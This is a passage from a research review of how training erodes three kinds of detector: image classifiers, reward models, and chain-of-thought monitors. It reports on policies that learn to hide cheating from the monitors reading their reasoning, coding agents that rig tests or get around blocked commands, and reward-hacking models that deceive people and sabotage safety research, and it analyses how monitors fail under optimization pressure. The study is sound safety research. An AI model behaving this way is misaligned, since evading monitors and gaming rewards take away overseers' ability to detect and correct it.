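A looser version of the argument does not involve distance. Suppose a policy is honest at least occasionally, and a monitor accepts every honest answer and rejects every dishonest one. A developer could then build a slow but honest system by sampling answers from the policy until one passed, so anyone who claims to have such a monitor also claims to have such a system. This is a weaker reason for doubt than Tramèr's check, because researchers had tried and failed for years to build robust image classifiers, whereas checking an answer is often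 easier than producing one.

### Training on errors that a search has found

Adversarial training for images adds slightly altered pictures to the training data. Each picture keeps its original label, which is still correct because a tiny alteration doesn't change what the picture shows. An answer that a policy has written from scratch has no original label to keep, so adversarial training for reward models needs another source of labels. Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, uses disagreement between two reward models for this.

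1. Train the adversarial policy described earlier, which writes answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second one scores poorly.
2. Keep an answer if the target scores it above the average for the starting model's answers and the two reward models disagree about it much more than they do about ordinary answers.
3. Pair it with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the target also scores above average, and record the ordinary answer as the better one. No human compares the two.
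4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model in the same way, and repeat. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

Step 3 assumes that strong disagreement between the two reward models is a sign of poor quality. When the researchers checked this with a gold model, disagreement and quality were almost unrelated among ordinary answers (correlation −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among adversarial answers. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss answers that fool both reward models.

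On real preference data, policies trained with the new reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary one. In the gold-model experiments, policies' peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was protection against decline. The method tripled computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

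Some of this benefit may not require a search for errors. Another method adds training comparisons with answers taken from unrelated prompts. Training on these answers was a strong defence even though they never fooled the reward model in the attack tests. However, policies were less stable than with Adv-RM.

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that looks for a reward model's errors in both directions without a second reward model. To find good answers that score too low, REFORM starts with a language model trained on the human preferences. At each step, the language model proposes its most probable next tokens, and REFORM chooses one that gives the text so far a low score. To find bad answers that score too high, it starts with a model trained on the same preferences reversed and chooses tokens that raise the score. REFORM treats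 an answer as good or bad according to which model wrote it, whereas Adv-RM relies on disagreement between reward models.

They did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, since earlier work suggested that these pairs have the most influence. They added a new answer to the training data only if it reversed the pair's original order, for example a good answer that scored below the bad one. They then retrained the reward model from scratch.

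To measure the gain, Pathmanathan and Huang altered test answers by adding unnecessary length, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy than the originals, except when harmful words were capitalized. The paper charts these gains but doesn't give exact figures. After retraining, accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine extra mistakes, which could be chance.

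By the standards of image research, the evidence for REFORM is weaker than the evidence for Adv-RM. The researchers chose the four alterations in advance and didn't run a new search against the retrained models. They did use the retrained models to select answers and train policies, and found little or no loss of quality, but some of this optimization was weak. For instance, choosing the best of 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats from the original policy. They don't claim that REFORM makes reward models robust in general.

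Robustness has reduced accuracy more in image classifiers than in reward models. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a leading defence in 2022 guaranteed correct labels for 77.8% of images under very small alterations, while the best undefended classifier labelled 91% of ordinary images correctly. When the alterations were three times as large, though still invisible, the guarantee covered only 54.6% of images, less than the 62% of unaltered images that AlexNet labelled correctly in 2012. Adv-RM slightly raised its reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark, from 83.3% to 84.0%. But it offers no guarantee, and accuracy may have held up only because it removed a fairly narrow set of errors.

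The errors it removed also differed between reward models. One leading model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a third to answers without punctuation. Attacks carried over weakly in one case and not at all between the other two models. Developers therefore can't expect to repair one reward model with errors found on another. Image classifiers share more errors, and the same altered image often fools several of them.

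Adversarial training makes later attacks harder but does not stop them. Tseng and colleagues found this with their Go programs, and policies trained with Adv-RM's reward models also eventually got worse. We would expect this if each search finds some patterns of error and misses others. We would also expect it from very different detectors, as long as each had more weaknesses than its developers could feasibly look for.

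### New labels between rounds

Developers can also ask people to compare the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

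In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores at the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

More data explains part of the improvement. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, and by the end the reward model had four times as many as at the start. But using only the latest comparisons, which kept the number constant, also prevented the collapse. Training the reward model on answers like the ones the policy now writes therefore seems to matter too.

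The most reliable starting point for each round was the original policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had new data. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers.

Each round of human feedback resembles adversarial training, because the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates and human labelers correct the ranking. In a public discussion of FAR.AI's essay, a sceptic argued that the reward model only has to be right about answers close to those the current policy writes, so if it is easily fooled, the main consequence is that developers need more comparisons. One of the essay's authors largely agreed for ordinary RLHF, but warned that the number of comparisons needed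 could grow exponentially instead of linearly.

Suppose a reward model overrates 20 separate quirks of style. Labelers need to make 20 corrections if one per quirk is enough, but more than a million if the reward model generalizes so badly that every combination of quirks needs its own correction.

The author also worried that a policy might exploit the reward model faster than people could respond, and that people can't correct answers they can't judge. The sceptic expected temporary exploitation to be mostly harmless, but the author thought that training might strengthen a tendency to exploit the reward, and that later corrections might teach the model to hide this tendency instead of removing it. To avoid this, developers could return the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each correction, though this would require more labels.

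In the simulation, policies that restarted did better than those that continued, which gives some support to going back. But the result isn't evidence of hidden tendencies, because a loss of variety explains the failure to recover.

New labels help a monitor only if its input still contains the evidence, as it did when Fel and colleagues fitted new probes. If a chain of thought no longer contains signs of cheating, new labels won't help a monitor that reads it.

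### Limits on the optimizer

A developer who runs the search can limit it instead of repairing the detector. The operator of an image classifier doesn't run the attackers' search, so they may assume that attackers will change each pixel only slightly, but cannot enforce this limit.

Stopping early requires some measure of the true target. When training a model to write summaries, developers can ask people to judge a sample at intervals and stop training when quality begins to fall. When the reward includes a monitor's output, developers may have no separate check for cheating, in which case they can't tell when the early benefit ends.

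A KL penalty acted much like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. For a monitor, a limit that leaves room for useful training may be much too loose. Take again the policy that mentions its cheating in 98% of the traces where it cheats. Among those traces, it could reduce the share to 2% with a KL divergence of as little as

0.98 × log(0.98/0.02) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.98) ≈ 3.7 nats

Wolf and colleagues' policies still earned good gold scores at 50 to 200 nats of KL divergence. The comparison is rough, because the models and tasks differ and real training seldom makes only the smallest change needed. Still, a limit of 50 nats would leave plenty of room for obfuscation. Tighter limits may help, since a stronger KL penalty greatly reduced undetected lying in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. But they also restrict what the policy can learn.

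### Keeping the monitor out of training

The strictest limit is to leave the monitor's verdict out of training altogether. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's output, and never on what they learn by studying how the model produced it, such as by reading its chain of thought. His reason is that they need those techniques to detect misbehaviour.

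The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model as optimization pressure. He quotes a warning by Baker and colleagues that if developers fixed only the flawed tasks a monitor helped them find, the remaining flaws would be those the monitor can't reveal, and training could then favour hacks that it misses. Baker and colleagues had not found evidence of this effect.

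Companies also have commercial reasons to train on a model's reasoning. Long chains of thought cost money, and users like to read them, so a company may want to make them shorter and more presentable. Mowshowitz suggests ways to give users something to read without training the reasoning to be presentable. For example, the model could first decide in a short hidden chain of thought whether its full reasoning will be safe to show, and the company could display a summary if it isn't.

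This rule can't apply to a reward model, because a reward model's purpose is to provide a training signal. The nearest equivalent is a second reward model, or a panel of people, that developers use only to check the result.

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, doesn't think the rule is a reason to avoid research. His 2026 post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* responds to criticism of Goodfire, a company that had invested in this area. Nanda calls such research a normal part of safety work, and notes that he, FAR.AI and members of Anthropic's fellowship programme have all done it. He doesn't know whether using these methods to train frontier models would be good overall, but he thinks they could be very helpful and that it would be a mistake not to find out. He sees no immediate danger, because the methods would be very awkward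 for companies to add to their current training systems.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mowshowitz is concerned with models that people will rely on a monitor to check, while Nanda defends experiments whose results could show whether the rule is too strict. The experimental evidence is mixed, since penalties from a monitor worked well for Fel and colleagues but mostly failed for Wong and colleagues.

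One possible compromise is to train against one monitor and keep another for checking. The second monitor stays reliable only if the two make different mistakes. Wong and colleagues' results with judges not used in training are a reason not to assume that they do.

OpenAI's stated practice for chains of thought is close to Mowshowitz's rule. In an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the company says it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning to preserve monitorability. In practice this means controlling what automated graders can read. Redwood Research describes these graders as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that affect the reward. OpenAI reports that it has fixed the parts of its training where graders had accidentally seen the reasoning.

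Leaving the monitor out of training removes only one threat to it. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warning that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could still keep its deception out of its chain of thought. The traces from Anwar and colleagues' policies also became less informative when the reward depended only on the task. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports researchers' concern that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, which would leave a monitor with less to read even if OpenAI carefully kept the monitor out of training.

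| Defence | Image classifiers | Reward models | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive evaluation | Broke defences that had passed earlier tests | Found errors that borrowed attacks missed | Exposed failures that fixed tests missed |
| Training on errors found by search | Improves robustness, but new attacks succeed | Delays overoptimization | Untested |
| New labels between rounds | Not needed for small alterations | Reduces overoptimization without ending it | Restored probes; untested for reasoning |
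| Stopping early | Unavailable against an outside attacker | Works if people can check quality | Brief benefit, with an end that is hard to detect |
| KL penalty | Unavailable against an outside attacker | Similar to stopping early | Reduced undetected lies in one experiment; untested for reasoning |
| Keeping the detector out of training | Unavailable against an outside attacker | Defeats the reward model's purpose | Removes direct pressure, but traces may still become less informative |

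## Whether separate study of the three was justified

Adaptive evaluation transferred from images to reward models and monitors, but researchers still had to learn much about each detector by experiment. Studying the three failures separately wasted effort if a careful reader of the earlier work could have predicted most of the later findings, but the experiments were necessary if the important ones were unpredictable.

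Hindsight makes it hard to judge fairly whether separate study was justified. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists six sources of reward hacking and ten possible remedies, so a few were bound to match later events. A prediction deserves more credit if its author published it before the result and if informed people at the time expected something else.

### What earlier work predicted

The best-supported prediction is that a fixed detector becomes less reliable when training optimizes against it. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described the usual relationship between a learning system and its reward function as adversarial, with a potentially powerful agent acting against "a static object". Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reprinted the result of an Atari experiment in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new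 agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game fell sharply.

Nobody had yet tried this with a monitor that reads reasoning, but FAR.AI's 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, came close to describing what OpenAI's obfuscation experiments would show two years later. The essay considered training a model to have internal representations that an interpretability tool (a program for examining a network's internal workings) rates as human-like. It warned that the model might get a good rating while an undetected code largely determined its output.

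Other researchers had reason to expect the opposite. Baker and colleagues note that researchers had generally agreed that supervising a model's reasoning steps, instead of only its final answers, made models safer and easier to interpret. The research organization Ought had called it "safety by construction". Penalizing bad reasoning is a form of such supervision, so someone who relied on that work could reasonably have expected the penalty to make a chain of thought more trustworthy. The image research instead gave reason to expect that the monitor would fail, as it did in this experiment.

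Part of the result follows from arithmetic. Suppose a policy writes 60 honest answers and cheats in another 40, and a monitor flags 38 of those 40 and none of the honest ones. If the developer discards the flagged answers, 62 remain, including the two cheating answers the monitor missed. Its recall on the remaining answers is zero, although the policy hasn't learned anything. Baker and colleagues illustrate this for rejection sampling and add that reinforcement learning can then change the proportions of honest and cheating answers, depending on which behaviour is easier to learn and earns more reward. So researchers could have predicted the collapse in recall, but not how much cheating would remain.

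Image research also gave good reason to distrust accuracy on a fixed test set. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers on a top-ranked reward model in 2026 fits this well. The weakness was already partly known, since FAR.AI had noted in its essay that reward models for language could give high scores to gibberish even when developers kept retraining them. The later experiment measured this weakness in leading models.

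It was also predictable that closing one route would lead a search to others, because attackers had already shown this with image defences. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the same behaviour in coding agents. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

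### What earlier work did not predict

Nobody could have predicted from earlier results how much pressure a monitor would withstand. OpenAI had to measure where the penalty's early benefit ended. Baker and colleagues call the safe amount of pressure a critical subject for future research. They also leave open whether obfuscation appears suddenly in every kind of task at once or at different rates in different tasks.

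Extrapolation can fail even between two experiments on reward models. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what would happen if developers collected new human feedback during training and retrained the reward model. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in every round, the final gain is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the earlier illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, and d = 10, the formula gives a gain of about 4.2 for one round and 7.7 for four. But in Wolf and colleagues' simulation of repeated rounds, policies that continued from the previous round did not improve in this way. Their models were much smaller, so this doesn't refute the formula in its original setting, but it suggests that α and β can change between rounds, which Gao and colleagues had said researchers should check.

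It is harder to say whether earlier work could have predicted the early benefit of penalizing flagged reasoning. Image research gave no reason to expect one, because accuracy under attack falls from the start. FAR.AI warned in an essay that training against a helper could produce a system that looks better to the helper but is no more aligned, whereas the penalized policy did cheat less. In reward-model experiments, true performance rose before it fell, which would have suggested an early benefit. But that pattern would have been misleading for judges of school mathematics, because policies trained against them barely improved at any stage. A reader in 2024 could therefore have guessed at an early benefit, but without much confidence.

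Baker and colleagues predicted in March 2025 that training on outputs could affect reasoning. Developers train a model's answers to follow their usage policies, and because the same weights produce the chain of thought, this training might change it too. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a 2026 study by Hadida and colleagues confirmed that supervising outputs alone can cause obfuscation. But the prediction relied on knowledge of how language models work. Image classifiers and separate reward models don't write a second text that training on their outputs could affect.

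The same study found that the obfuscation could spread to unseen tasks. Image research didn't predict this, because the spread depends on what a policy learns. Altered pictures often fool networks they weren't designed for, but that shows that detectors share errors. Researchers also can't tell which behaviour will spread just from knowing that some can. Fel and colleagues, for example, found that their models carried honest behaviour over to a new task.

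Some related effects have even less in common with image research. Rogero reports that when Anthropic's models learned to reward hack, they also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Telling a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, worked better as a remedy than further training on human feedback. The remedy is incomplete, and researchers don't fully understand why it works. The flaw in the reward is the same with or without the instruction, so an account that considers only the detector and the optimization pressure can't explain the difference. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also cites evidence that training on invented documents about monitoring can make a model conceal things, even without feedback from a monitor.

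GPT-4o caught 95% of the two common hacks in a frontier model that was much better at programming, which was an encouraging surprise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested that an agent checking rewards would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent trying to earn them. The result is compatible with that suggestion if access to the model's reasoning counts as a kind of power. Still, a developer would have had no reason to expect such a high figure from the work on images or reward models, and GPT-4o achieved it when its verdict was not part of the reward.

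| Finding | Earlier evidence or prediction | Predictable from another detector? |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor misses most cheating once its verdict affects the reward | General warning in 2016, Atari result in 2018, FAR.AI's warning in 2023 | Yes |
| Good results on fixed tests can mislead | Attacks on published image defences in 2017 and 2018 | Yes |
| Penalizing flagged reasoning helps at first | Rise and fall for reward models in 2022 | Only as a guess |
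| How much pressure is safe | Formulas fitted to reward models | No |
| Training on outputs can obfuscate reasoning | Prediction in 2025, based on shared weights | No |
| Obfuscation can spread to unseen tasks | Shared errors among image classifiers | No |
| A weaker model can monitor a stronger one | Suggestion in 2016 that a checker must be more powerful | No |

### What the authors cited

Gao and colleagues knew about adversarial examples. Their related work section discusses them in a short paragraph that cites eight papers, including the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and a 2019 guide to evaluating robustness by Carlini, Madry and others. But most of their experimental methods came from elsewhere. They took the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the work on summaries, and they interpreted their results with Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law.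 They still had to measure a curve for reward models, because the image research did not provide one.

Baker and colleagues list 76 references, none of which is a paper on adversarial examples. The list includes Gao and colleagues' paper on overoptimization, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and five works on how people game rules and measures in institutions.

A citation also doesn't show that authors used a paper's findings. Baker and colleagues cite the overoptimization paper to support the claim that more capable agents may find more complex exploits. That paper warned about more capable future systems, but it found little effect of policy size in its own experiments.

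The paper on monitoring calls obfuscation "a new form of reward hacking" and claims to be the first to demonstrate it experimentally. That claim covers only models whose chains of thought conceal an intention to reward hack. Reasoning models had only recently appeared, so there had been little opportunity to demonstrate this earlier. Calling it a new form is more debatable. A model that rigged a test while producing harmless-looking reasoning exploited flaws in both the tests and the monitor. This is ordinary reward hacking, except that the reward also affects the reasoning.

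### What shared authors can show

Several people worked on more than one of the three failures. John Schulman coauthored both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2022 paper on overoptimization. Leo Gao, the lead author of the 2022 paper, also worked on OpenAI's monitoring experiments. Wojciech Zaremba, who had coauthored the 2013 paper on image classifiers, and Aleksander Madry, who had led influential work on adversarial training for images, worked on the monitoring experiments too.

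These names support only limited conclusions. In their statement of contributions, Baker and colleagues say that Bowen Baker ran the obfuscation experiments and Gao helped with early experiments and infrastructure. Madry and Zaremba advised on positioning and writing, and Melody Guan wrote most of the discussion of related work. Baker and colleagues don't credit the experimental design to anyone from image research. Image researchers could still have influenced it, since people pass on ideas in conversation and don't always cite what they consider common knowledge.

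The experiments offer weak evidence that ideas transferred. The 2022 paper and the monitoring paper both compared reinforcement learning with choosing among finished answers, and both checked the detector against a separate measure of the true target. But these are fairly obvious ways to test whether a detector still works, so two groups could have chosen them independently.

Adam Gleave's work provides a clearer example. He coauthored the attack on KataGo and a 2022 paper on uncertainty in reward models for language. In an essay, FAR.AI used the Go attack to argue that a system in training could exploit the tools that check it, and proposed studying attacks on helpers such as interpretability tools. In 2025, Cundy and Gleave trained policies against a lie detector that reads activations. This progression from an attack to a general argument to an experiment on a monitor shows that the connection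 could help someone choose an experiment. It doesn't show that image research in particular was necessary, since the attack was on a Go program.

### How MIRI groups the failures

Rogero's September 2026 report defines reward hacking broadly, as any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores well but isn't what the developer intended. Its examples include a boat that circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing a race, and coding agents that rig their tests. Another is an OpenAI reward model, built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train new models, and the mentions became more frequent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned of such feedback loops in 2016, giving the example of popular advertisements that become more popular because a website displays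 them in larger type.

The definition even includes an image classifier that was trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays but learned to identify scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This differs from an adversarial example because nobody searched for images that would fool the classifier. Instead, training optimized the classifier itself, and the imperfect score was its accuracy on the training scans.

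The two failures could still be linked. If a hospital later used this classifier as a detector, its tendency to recognize hospitals would be a structured error, and a search for misleading scans might well find it. A shortcut that scores well in one training process can therefore become a weakness that another process exploits.

Rogero doesn't discuss adversarial examples and mentions obfuscation only in the section on remedies, as something that can happen when developers include a monitor in the training signal. This makes sense for a report about what current models do, since adversarial images usually involve an outside attacker and obfuscation results from an attempted remedy. But it makes a shared pattern harder to see, because it presents the monitor as a remedy with a side effect rather than as another imperfect score that training can exploit.

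### The case for separate study

The strongest reason to study the failures separately is that researchers could not use an analogy between them in place of measurements. Overoptimization and obfuscation each needed their own way of checking the true target. Researchers could infer from work on adversarial images that these measurements were worth making, but could not predict the results from it.

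In a single field, researchers might also have applied too narrow a definition of an attack, taken from work on adversarial images, to the other two problems. Most of that work concerned very small changes to pixels, which FAR.AI's essay called a limited model of the threat. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* had noted in 2018 that it was unclear how to define an adversarial alteration in general. If researchers had defined attacks on reward models as small rewordings of good answers, they would have missed the gibberish and struggled to describe a policy that stops mentioning its plans.

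Image researchers also had few solutions to offer. The FAR.AI essay describes a leading defence that correctly classified 74% of ordinary images but only 43% of images with small adversarial changes. The essay estimates a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms society, and proposes looking instead for ways of aligning AI that would work even with exploitable components.

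Some distinctions are useful because the problems they separate need different repairs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* separates reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. As an example of tampering, an agent playing the video game *Super Mario World* could in theory use a quirk that lets players run arbitrary code to give itself a higher score. A more accurate reward model would help with gaming but not with tampering, which calls for more secure software and hardware.

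### The case against it

Separate study might have delayed adaptive evaluation, but the dates only partly support this. The 2018 agenda says that experiments from 2017 and 2018 had already found agents exploiting frozen reward models. Those experiments learned rewards from human preferences, using a method that was itself new in 2017. OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in 2024 and published results from training against a monitor in March 2025. Overoptimization couldn't be measured carefully until researchers had a cheaper substitute for human judgments, and reading more of the research on images wouldn't have given them one.

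The delay is easier to see in ordinary practice. Pathmanathan and Huang still tested their repaired reward models mainly on four alterations chosen in advance, eight years after Carlini and Wagner had shown how badly such tests could mislead. Public rankings of reward models can also favor accuracy on fixed comparisons. Better contact with image research would plausibly have helped, with the modest extra work of running a new search against each repaired detector.

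Having several names for the same thing is a smaller problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that others had called reward hacking "reward corruption", and it uses "reward gaming" for only one kind of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. Skalse and colleagues used "reward hacking" in the title of their paper, but Baker and colleagues list that paper under a title with "reward gaming". A researcher who searches for one of these terms could miss relevant work under another. "Obfuscated" is worse, because a search for it returns image papers about gradients alongside work on monitors.

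It is less clear that researchers were repeatedly surprised by the same thing. FAR.AI's essay says that people working on AI safety had often assumed that robustness would improve naturally as systems became more capable. Knowledge of the image research could have prevented that kind of mistake. The optimism about supervising reasoning steps may be another example. But Baker and colleagues knew that learned scores fail under optimization pressure, and tested for this failure. Skalse and colleagues had concluded in 2022 that developers must in practice prevent reward hacking by restricting the available policies, limiting optimization, or not optimizing a reward at all. Avoiding strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought is one way to limit optimization, so the theory already included the general remedy, but not a way to determine the right limit for a particular monitor.

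On balance, the separate experiments were justified, because most of the findings that developers need, such as how much optimization pressure is safe and how unseen tasks are affected, did not follow from work on another detector. Keeping the literatures separate was harder to justify, because researchers could have borrowed the warnings about fixed tests and fixed detectors without assuming that the three failures shared a cause.
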